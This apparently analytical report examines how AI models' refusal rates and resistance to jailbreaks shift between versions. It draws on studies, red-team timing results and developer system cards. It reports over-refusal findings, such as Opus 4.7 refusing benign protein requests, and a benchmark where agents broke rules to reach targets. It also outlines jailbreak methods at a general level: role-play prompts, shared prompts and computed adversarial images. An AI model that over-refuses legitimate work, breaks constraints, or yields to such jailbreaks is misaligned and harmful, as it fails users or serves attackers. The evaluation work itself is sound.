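Heverin treats GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as variants that existed side by side. Compliance was 4.37% for GPT-4o and 5.28% for GPT-4.1. This difference could easily arise by chance, even if all the rewordings are counted as independent tests, so it is weak evidence of a regression for anyone who reads the models as successive versions.

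The same noise can produce the flips in the opening example. Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 requests with a probability of 95%, independently each time. Two runs of the same version would then differ on about 95 requests, roughly 48 in each direction, which is more than the 30 in the table. Real models should flip less often, because they refuse many requests every time. Testers can measure the background rate by running the old version twice, ideally with several wordings of each request. Only flips beyond that rate are evidence of an update's effect.

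### Changes under the same name

In 2023, Chen and colleagues drew wide attention to changes in refusal between model versions by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They sent each version the same prompts through OpenAI's API, with the default system prompt and low randomness. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21.0% in March to 5.0% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2.0% to 8.0%. With one well-known role-play jailbreak, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78.0% to 31.0%.

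These models are long out of date, but the result still shows that two products from the same company can change in opposite directions over the same three months. Chen and colleagues also found that the June version of GPT-4 followed many instructions less faithfully, and they suggested this as a common factor behind several of the changes. It may also have contributed to the fall in jailbreak success, since a role-play jailbreak works only if the model follows the instruction to play the role.

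OpenAI gave those versions separate dates. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built to look for unannounced changes. Every two weeks it asks several models to repeat 3,121 texts from Wikipedia, which cover 421 social issues from gun policy to religion. The team fixed the revision of each article so that the input stays the same. Since the texts are encyclopedia articles, nearly every refusal is an over-refusal.

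In September 2025, the models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the texts on average. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, in line with OpenAI's stated aim of fewer refusals. Refusals also changed while a model's name stayed the same. GPT-4.1 refused substantially more texts related to Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing texts on medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues note that the first change coincided with the war in Gaza and the second with a Texas bill on mailing abortion pills, but they have no evidence of a link.

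The method has weaknesses. A category may contain only 40 texts, so two changed results can move its refusal rate by five percentage points. The team detects refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases compiled from each model's first run, so a model that later phrased its refusals differently would seem to refuse less. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals gave the length of the text as a reason. From 15 August the team retried such texts in shortened form, but this should have reduced refusals, so it does not explain the rise on Israel.

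A refusal can also disappear in a model's next version. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots assess pseudo-science, describes two models from different families that refused to score the reliability of ethnonationalist claims. One refused in all 15 runs in one interface, but the same version returned a score of 25 every time through the API. The other refused in only some runs, under settings that should have made its replies identical. The next version in each family no longer refused. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but random variation is unlikely to explain the change in the model that refused all 15 times.

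### Two generations of models that accept images

Most such comparisons use text alone, but *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026) also covers images. The team, from the data-labelling company Appen, asked 26 professional red teamers, people who test systems by attacking them, to write 726 adversarial prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half contained an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. Of the 363 image prompts, 211 had the harmful request in the accompanying text and a harmless picture, 89 had the request written inside the image, and 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text.

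The researchers sent all the prompts to four models and later to four models they treated as the successors. They sent each prompt as a single message through the API. Human raters scored each reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written it. They also marked generic refusals, such as a bare statement that the model could not help. The two phases produced 82,256 ratings.

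| Model | Attack success, with images | Attack success, text only | Ratings of 3 or more (moderately harmful or worse) | Generic refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% | 15.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 12% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% | 53.4% | 2.1% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% | 43.4% | 0.8% |
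| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% | 26.9% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 had a much higher attack success rate than GPT-4o when a prompt included an image and a slightly lower one when it did not. Claude's rate rose for both kinds of prompt. The overall rate fell from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen models. These last two comparisons are not clean tests of an update because the newer models also differ in size or design. Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni is an omni-model.

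The effect of adding an image also changed from one generation to the next. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were more vulnerable to text than to images, and Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to images, but the gap almost disappeared in all three successors. Only Pixtral Large still had a wide gap, and it was more vulnerable to text. A developer who found that images were the safer input for GPT-4o would therefore have been wrong to assume the same of GPT-5.

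GPT-4o's low rate with images seems to come from refusing most of those prompts. The team estimated that it had an 83% chance of giving a generic refusal with an image and a 40% chance without one. GPT-5 almost never gave a generic refusal, but 73% of its ratings were for other kinds of harmless replies, roughly as one would expect from its safe-completion training. Because the study had no separate set of harmless image prompts, it cannot show how many of GPT-4o's refusals were excessive.

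The GPT result also depends on a very low threshold. Judging by the rating counts, Ford and colleagues treated a reply as a successful attack even if a rater called it only "mildly harmful", which their scale defines as having a minor, negligible impact. These mild ratings rose from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 13.9% for GPT-5. Ratings of at least moderate harm fell from 15.2% to 12.7%, and ratings of extreme harm fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. GPT-5 was therefore safer than GPT-4o overall under a stricter threshold. Claude's rate still rose under the stricter threshold, from 5.7% to 8.2%, but by less. The published severity counts combine image and text prompts, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's large increase with images would remain under the stricter threshold.

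These small differences are hard to interpret because different people rated the two generations. The first phase had 17 raters and the second had 12, and one of the statistical models includes 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both. A stricter second panel could have made the newer models look worse. That would not explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved, but it could account for part of the rise in mild ratings, because raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was harmless or mildly harmful. If the second panel had also scored a sample of the older replies, the results would have shown any difference in strictness.

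The paper also reports its results inconsistently. The table above uses the attack success rates from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives GPT-4o rates of 6.7% with images and 4.3% in text. By those figures, the text rate rose by about 22 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 instead of falling by 4. The main text puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 3% for both kinds of prompt, which would make its successor's regression larger. It also describes Claude as the family that refused most in both phases, but by the counts, GPT-4o refused most in the first phase and Qwen Omni in the second.

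One of the team's statistical models estimated that attacks succeeded 26% of the time with a harmless image and harmful text, 20% with a harmful image and harmless text, and 18% with a request written inside the image. These differences are only suggestive because the model did not fully converge, meaning the fitting stopped before it reached a stable solution. The study's most secure result is that generic refusals nearly disappeared from GPT and Claude, a change too large to be explained by a few raters. There is weaker evidence that Claude became more harmful, and even less that GPT did.

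### Three versions of Claude Opus

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is narrower but gives a much clearer view of one update. It tested refusal of requests about protein design, where the same techniques can help someone develop a medicine or make a toxin. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. Within each set the task stays much the same, such as designing a molecule that binds to a given protein, but the protein changes. The benign prompt uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt uses one from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use prompt uses one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls.

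In May 2026, the team sent every prompt five times to 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Three judge models from companies with no model in the main comparison labelled the replies by majority vote. The table shows refusal rates for the three Opus versions.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
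| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the same overall refusal rate and agreed on nearly every try. They differed on 6 of 703 paired tries, with 3 flips in each direction (McNemar statistic 0.17). Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 tries changed to a refusal and 1 changed from a refusal (McNemar statistic 107.08). These 113 flips are far more than the 6 between the first two versions, which are a measure of background noise.

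Five tries at the same prompt are not independent, so the larger statistic overstates the evidence. Using the majority outcome for each prompt avoids this problem. On that basis, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. The statistic is then (23 − 1)² / 23, or about 21.0, still well above 3.84. The detailed results list 21 of the 23 prompts as benign and 2 as borderline, though the paper's discussion describes all 23 as benign.

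The team measures how well a model separates the two kinds of request using Youden's *J*, which here is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign prompt would score 1, and one that refused everything would score 0. *J* was nearly the same for Opus 4.5 (0.671) and Opus 4.6 (0.667), then fell to 0.234 with Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues therefore call the Opus 4.7 update a regression, even though the overall refusal rate rose.

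This fairly describes the results on these prompts, which show a large increase in over-refusal and no gain in catching harmful requests. But the test could not have shown a gain, because all three versions refused every dual-use prompt and every try at 15 separate requests that the team had written to be openly harmful. None of these prompts was a jailbreak, so the results don't show whether Opus 4.7 became harder to jailbreak. The dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research on dangerous proteins, and some biologists would consider it excessive to refuse those too.

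It is also uncertain whether the model itself changed. Of 2,223 refusals from the four Claude models in the study, 2,218 cited safety policy as the main reason, and all the refusals of the 15 openly harmful requests were blocks by a content filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate model, refused 32.3%, 91.5% and 100% of the requests in the three groups, almost exactly the same as Opus 4.5 and 4.6. One filter in front of all three models would explain the match, and a stricter filter in front of Opus 4.7 would explain the new refusals. Weidener and colleagues therefore describe their results as a property of Anthropic's whole service rather than of the models' weights. They ran all the versions in the same month, so they cannot tell whether the older ones behaved the same way at release.

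The refusals depended heavily on the task. Together, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests for structure predictions of ordinary human proteins and 83.6% of requests for help designing an enzyme from the same group of proteins. A test made up mostly of structure predictions would have found much less over-refusal. The results also do not carry over to other subjects. Ford and colleagues found fewer generic refusals in a newer Claude Sonnet on general misconduct, while the RefusalBench team found more refusals in a newer Claude Opus on biology. The findings do not conflict, because they cover different models and periods, but neither shows that Claude has generally become stricter or looser.

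### Stability within model families

Comparisons across several companies show no consistent trend either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent could break a rule to reach its target. Misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, most clearly in Grok and GPT. Breaking a rule is not always a failure to refuse a request, so these results are only indirect evidence about refusal, but they do show that an upgrade may not preserve safe behaviour.

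Hasan and Biswas reported a more reassuring result in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (May 2026). Refusal was more stable within a model family than between families, even over several generations. They tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four sets of prompts and collected more than 7.1 million replies. They believe that each developer's post-training gives its models a lasting pattern of refusal, and that results from one version are a reasonably good guide to others in the same family.

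The differences between families were large. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, over-refusal ranged from 0.04% for Mistral 7B to 40.70% for Airavata, a model for Indian languages. The evidence for stability within families is less convincing. Hasan and Biswas tested whether families differed more from each other than versions within a family did, and neither result was significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.07 for over-refusal and *p* = 0.14 for harmful replies). With only a few generations per family, the test had little statistical power.

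Their detailed results also contain sizeable changes, as do those in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested many of the same models. That study asked each model to adopt a persona, such as a Black or a Muslim person, and then rate how offensive a text was. Refusing was a mistake, because rating an offensive text is harmless. The table compares over-refusal by three generations of Llama models of nearly the same size.

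| Model | ToxiGen, statements about social groups (Hasan and Biswas) | OR-Bench, harmless requests that sound harmful (Hasan and Biswas) | Rating offensive texts (Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.62% | 10.38% | 76.54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.08% | 11.12% | 23.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.61% | 3.67% | 6.12% |

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, over-refusal more than doubled on one set of prompts, barely changed on another and fell by more than two thirds on the third. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it fell on all three. Hasan and Biswas describe the Llama results on ToxiGen as a rise from 6.62% to 8.61%, which leaves out the peak in between. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues scored responses by searching for stock phrases, while Hasan and Biswas used judge models. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but it cannot explain why results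 differ between the two prompt sets in the same study.

Other model families also changed between generations, and not all in the same direction. In the persona study, over-refusal on offensive texts fell from 17.27% for Qwen1.5 32B to zero for Qwen2.5 32B, but rose from 0.19% for Gemma 7B to 13.18% for Gemma 2 9B.

The standard of comparison explains the stability found in Hasan and Biswas's audit better than the age of the models does. A change from 11% to 4% is small beside a range of 40 percentage points between model families, but it matters to someone who relies on one of those models. Hasan and Biswas also compared overall rates rather than individual prompts, so they would have missed changes in individual responses that cancelled out. The newest models in their audit were Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, but Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found large changes in open models from the same years.

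The models' openness may matter more than their age. Researchers who download a model normally test it without the company's filters, whereas the tests of Claude and GPT went through the companies' services, which may add filters. If a filter caused the extra refusals for Opus 4.7, no test of downloaded weights could have found that kind of change. Hasan and Biswas also caution that future generations will resemble past ones only if developers keep the same post-training objectives.

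Their audit measures over-refusal more reliably than harmful replies. Across models and prompt sets, the two judge models' estimates had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated rate of harmful replies to toxic prompts was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. That tenfold difference is larger than many of the changes between versions that such a test is meant to detect. Across the 21 models, rates of over-refusal and harmful replies were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.03).

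## Whether known jailbreaks still work after an update

Whether a jailbreak still works after a chatbot update depends on what the attack relies on. Some attacks need an exact wording, some use a general method that people can reword, and others exploit the precise weights of one model.

### What a jailbreak relies on

A known jailbreak prompt is the easiest kind to stop because the company can add its text to the model's refusal training or teach an outside filter to block it. A filter that reads text can stay in place when the company replaces the model behind it. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also used activation classifiers, which detect signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. These patterns of activity differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. A known prompt may also stop working without any patch if new training happens to change how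 the model reacts to that wording.

Some jailbreaks are harder to remove because they exploit behavior that companies want to keep. Role-play jailbreaks, for example, rely on a model's willingness to follow instructions and stay in character. If a patch covers only the wordings the company has seen, users can write new ones. An update can also weaken a jailbreak without stopping it, as Chen and colleagues found with a role-play jailbreak on GPT-4.

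An attacker who has a model's weights can instead compute an attack. Unlike fine-tuning, this leaves the weights θ alone and adjusts the input *x*, such as the pixels of an image, to minimise

−log *p*θ(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the harmful reply that the attacker wants. The result depends on θ, so an input that works very well for one set of weights may do nothing for another. In principle, this makes computed attacks the most likely to fail after an update.

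### Prompts shared online

The early jailbreaks for ChatGPT were mostly long prompts that users wrote by hand and shared. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 of them from four platforms. They averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and often combined several techniques. In the study's tests, some succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

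This prompt worked when the researchers tried it, which suggests that months of public exposure had not led to an effective patch. Its 240 days online do not show that it worked throughout that time, because a prompt can stay on a website long after a company has blocked it.

The study also found 28 user accounts that had worked on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Revising prompts this way helps a type of attack keep working after any one prompt is patched. The models in the study are long obsolete, but people still reword attacks, and software can now do it for them.

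### Images computed for one model

The best evidence on computed attacks comes from Schaeffer and colleagues' *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). The team optimised images to jailbreak models that accept both pictures and text, and each image was meant to work with many different harmful requests. In tests covering more than 40 models with various image encoders, language models and training data, the images mostly failed on models they were not made for.

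Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image made to jailbreak one model sometimes worked on another that started from identical weights but had additional training, whether on new image data or on more of the same. Images did not transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. In two-stage training, developers first train only the connector between the image encoder and the language model, then train the connector and the language model together. One-stage training skips the first step. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how image information enters the language model is critical to whether an attack transfers.

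This suggests that a computed image might still partly work after a small update, such as a later checkpoint (a saved copy) from the same training run or a further round of fine-tuning. It would probably fail after a large one, such as a new base model, a new image encoder or a different training procedure. The attacker would then need the new weights to compute another image. For closed models such as GPT and Claude, an attacker would have to make the image on an open model and hope it also worked on the closed one.

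One possible reason for the failures is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, leaving plenty of room for a pattern that exploits the quirks of a single model. Text offers fewer choices, and an earlier attack, GCG, produced text strings that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

A better optimisation method could still find transferable images, so a failed search does not prove they are impossible. The result is also little evidence about computed attacks on speech, or about pictures that contain a written request. Such pictures work only if the model can read the request, and newer models tend to read better.

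### How long a new jailbreak takes

When an old jailbreak stops working, the model is protected only until someone finds another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert jailbroke the first system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

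The 10-minute result shows that a publicly known jailbreak can work on a leading system. The comparison is weaker evidence about updates, because the institute did not name the systems and they may come from different companies.

The improvement was also narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across companies, the time for the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Open-weight models had improved much less, and a company cannot patch a jailbreak in copies that people have already downloaded.

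The institute attributes the gains to companies' work on safeguards more than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). An update that makes a model more capable may therefore not make it more resistant to old jailbreaks.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story from May, reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute later tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds while OpenAI improved the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked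 to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

These figures should not be read as a trend, because the seven-hour figure concerns biology and the 2026 results concern hacking. In the GPT-5.6 tests, the institute could also see the exact policy wording, the monitoring model's reasoning and live feedback from the filters, none of which a real attacker would have. Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defences improve, so the safeguards could have improved even if the times are similar.

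*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. The UK institute did jailbreak GPT-5.6, so a model that resists in one test may still fail against testers with more time or better information.

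### Patches and retests

Outsiders often learn little about a patch. In June 2026, the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, had made ChatGPT produce sexual and graphically violent images by slightly changing innocent-looking prompts. OpenAI replied it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026).

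OpenAI's wording suggests it tried to block a class of prompts, not just the ones it had been shown. But the article mentions no retest, so it is unclear whether new wordings still get through or whether the fix also blocks harmless requests. The case concerns images that ChatGPT made, not images that users gave it. Lee, Cho and colleagues found that GPT-5's refusals to make images were all system blocks, so OpenAI may have changed only a filter. Mindgard sells security services and benefits from publicity about such flaws, but OpenAI's added safeguards suggest the problem was real.

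OpenAI gives more detail about a jailbreak it found while testing GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further protections. However, the UK institute found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests.

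A later update could undo such a patch, so companies need to retry old attacks on each new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes such tests for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra with its safeguards in place and found "no material regressions". Neither the old cybersecurity jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But a search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

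These results are consistent with known attacks being easier to stop than new ones. But OpenAI does not say how many old jailbreaks it tried or define a material regression. It also counted a jailbreak as successful only if it led to a working exploit, so one that drew some harmful advice but no complete exploit would have counted as a failed attack.

OpenAI also tested the models without outside safeguards, using a fixed set of jailbreak attacks. It had instructed other AI models to write these attacks against earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of attacks each version refused.

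| Subject of attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Most of the biology and violence attacks that worked on GPT-5.5 must also have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, since both versions refused so few. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The company had significantly strengthened the safeguards around GPT-5.6, which this test left out, whereas it invested more in training Astra itself to resist attacks.

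Astra's high scores partly reflect resistance to attacks it had not seen in training. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The table combines the results for both halves, but even if every successful attack came from this half, its success rate would be twice the overall rate, or 5.4% for high-risk biology and 17% for cybersecurity.

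The comparison with earlier versions is less fair, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat those versions and not Astra. This partly explains the earlier versions' low scores. OpenAI therefore also used attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and Astra again did better than its predecessors. This is a harder test of an update, because the attacker can try something else when an old method fails.

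## What developers report when a new version replaces an old one

Before a developer replaces a model, it retests old jailbreaks and compares the two versions on ordinary harmful requests. It usually publishes some of the comparison results in a system card or model card, a document that describes how the company tested the model. Developers can run tests that outsiders cannot, because they can switch off the filters, use real users' conversations and rerun versions they have withdrawn. But they also choose the prompts, the grader and which results to publish.

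### How a developer tests a release candidate

A developer keeps fixed sets of prompts, sorted by type of harm and type of input, such as text alone or text with an image. It sends the prompts to both the new model and the old one, and an automatic grader checks each reply against the company's policies.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) still presented these evaluations as tests of refusal. They checked whether o1 and GPT-4o complied with harmful requests, and whether they refused harmless ones on related topics, such as a request to translate a sentence about bombs. Later models scored so highly on these older sets that they had little room to improve. By GPT-5.1, OpenAI was reporting results on its Production Benchmarks, a harder set based on difficult conversations with real users. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI typically uses very long conversations in which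 earlier turns contain bad replies from past models, and the model being tested has to recover from them.

The main score in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is the share of replies that do not break the company's policies. A refusal and a harmless answer both count as successes, so the score does not show how often a model refuses. OpenAI runs these tests without its system-level safeguards, so the results reflect the model's behavior more closely than the product's.

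Human testers look for problems that fixed prompts miss. At Google, specialists from outside the development team attack the model and pass their main findings to its developers. A new model must also meet child safety thresholds before launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro met them, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), but the company gives neither the thresholds nor the scores.

### Google's model cards

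In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on its automated safety tests, by 4.1% with text and 9.6% with images. The table shows the equivalent results for two later models, from the Gemini 3.1 Pro card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). Google gives the later results as absolute changes, which means percentage points.

| Test | Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 3 Pro |
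|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.1 | +0.10 |
| Safety in several languages | +0.1 | +0.11 |
| Image safety | −2.3 | −0.33 |
| Tone of refusals | +3.8 | +0.02 |
| Unjustified refusals | −10.4 | −0.08 |

The −3.1 for Gemini 3 Flash is almost certainly a gain in safety, though it could easily be mistaken for another loss like Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Google DeepMind states that Gemini 3 Flash outperforms its predecessor on safety. It also uses the label "non-egregious" only for safety figures with a plus sign, which makes sense if a plus means more violations. For tone, a plus is an improvement, according to a footnote in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, so the same sign has opposite meanings in different rows. Google colours gains green and losses red, but copying the figures without the colours removes that information.

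The figure for unjustified refusals is harder to interpret. It probably means that Gemini 3 Flash needlessly refused 10.4 points less often, since that fits the test's name and Google says the model kept unjustified refusals low. But Google also describes the test as measuring a model's ability to answer borderline prompts safely, and a 10.4-point drop in that ability would be a serious loss.

The footnotes can mislead too. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro table, the column heading lists Gemini 3 Pro as the comparison, but the footnote on tone lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because it was left over from an earlier card. Google refers readers of both cards to a third document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for the evaluation approach and the safety policies.

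The figures have limited value because Google publishes only the changes in violation rates, not the rates themselves. A fall of 3.1 points could take the rate from 30% to 26.9%, or from 3.2% to 0.1%. Google DeepMind says staff reviewed the replies its graders had flagged and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. A review of flagged replies cannot find harmful replies that the graders missed.

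Google also revises its tests and warns that scores in different cards are not directly comparable, so readers cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Flash recovered the safety that Gemini 2.5 Flash had lost with images. The lack of comparable scores matters more as releases become more frequent. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists five Flash versions dated between December 2025 and September 2026, and a card for Gemini 4 Argon that Google updated in October. If each of four updates raised violations by 0.4 points, every card could accurately report a small change, but the last model would be 1.6 points worse than the first.

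Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro also accept audio and video, but neither table includes a safety result for those inputs. Google's figures therefore do not show whether an update that preserved refusals in text also preserved them in speech.

### OpenAI's text and image scores

OpenAI reruns older models on its current tests and publishes the scores for several generations in one table. These scores are from the July 2026 GPT-5.6 card, where 1 is a perfect result. The first four columns show the reasoning versions of each model.

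| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: violent crime | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Text: nonviolent crime | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Text: extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Text: hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Text: self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
| Text: gore | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
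| Text: sexual content | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Text: sexual content about minors | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| Images: extremism | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.975 |
| Images: hate | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Images: self-harm | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| Images: erotic content | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.986 |

Scores improved unevenly over these five versions. They rose for hate, but GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on extremism and self-harm. OpenAI concludes that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to earlier ones except on gore, where Sol scored 0.708 and two smaller versions, Terra and Luna, scored 0.600 and 0.585. OpenAI's gore policy covers only graphic or gratuitous descriptions. Help with violence is covered by the violent crime test, where scores changed much less.

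Some of the test sets seem to be very small. Every extremism score for text in the July card and a later one from August is a multiple of 1/53, after rounding, so the set probably has 53 prompts. The fall from 1.000 to 0.925 would then mean four bad replies. Since GPT-5.4 had no failures, four prompts got worse and none got better, which gives a McNemar statistic of (4 − 1)² / 4, or 2.25, below the 3.84 needed for significance. At least six prompts would have had to get worse, a drop of about 11 percentage points. It is therefore only weakly reassuring that a regression on such a set is not statistically significant.

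The gore scores are consistent with a set of 65 prompts on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave six more bad replies than GPT-5.5. That difference is significant if six prompts got worse and none improved (a statistic of 4.2), but not if seven got worse and one improved (3.1). Results for each prompt would show whether the difference is significant, but OpenAI publishes only the overall scores.

The table also gives some limited evidence on whether refusals in text and with images change together. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the text scores changed most for extremism, self-harm and hate, and the image scores for all three moved in the same direction, though much less. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, the extremism score improved for text and got slightly worse for images. The two tests use different prompts, so even closely matching scores would not show that a model treats the same request the same way in both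 forms.

### Updates without a new name

A model can change as much while keeping its name as it does when a new version replaces it. OpenAI made such a change on 3 October 2025, when it updated how GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, responded to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of what the company wanted. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model that was ChatGPT's default until August 2026, in May and June. The August card covers both updates.

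| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Text: sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Text: sexual content about minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Text: self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
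| Images: self-harm | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.894 | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| Images: extremism | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.950 |

The May update raised the score for sexual content about minors by 16 points and the score for gore by 19. Both increases are larger than any change between named versions in the earlier table. Over the two updates, self-harm scores rose by similar amounts with text and with images. Training on text may have carried over to images, or OpenAI may have trained the model on both.

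GPT-5.6 Sol then lost some of these gains. OpenAI found no significant difference from the June version on text except for gore and sexual content, and it relies on an extra filter to stop graphic erotic replies from reaching users. Like Anthropic's system-prompt fix for Claude, the filter compensates for a weakness in the model without changing the model.

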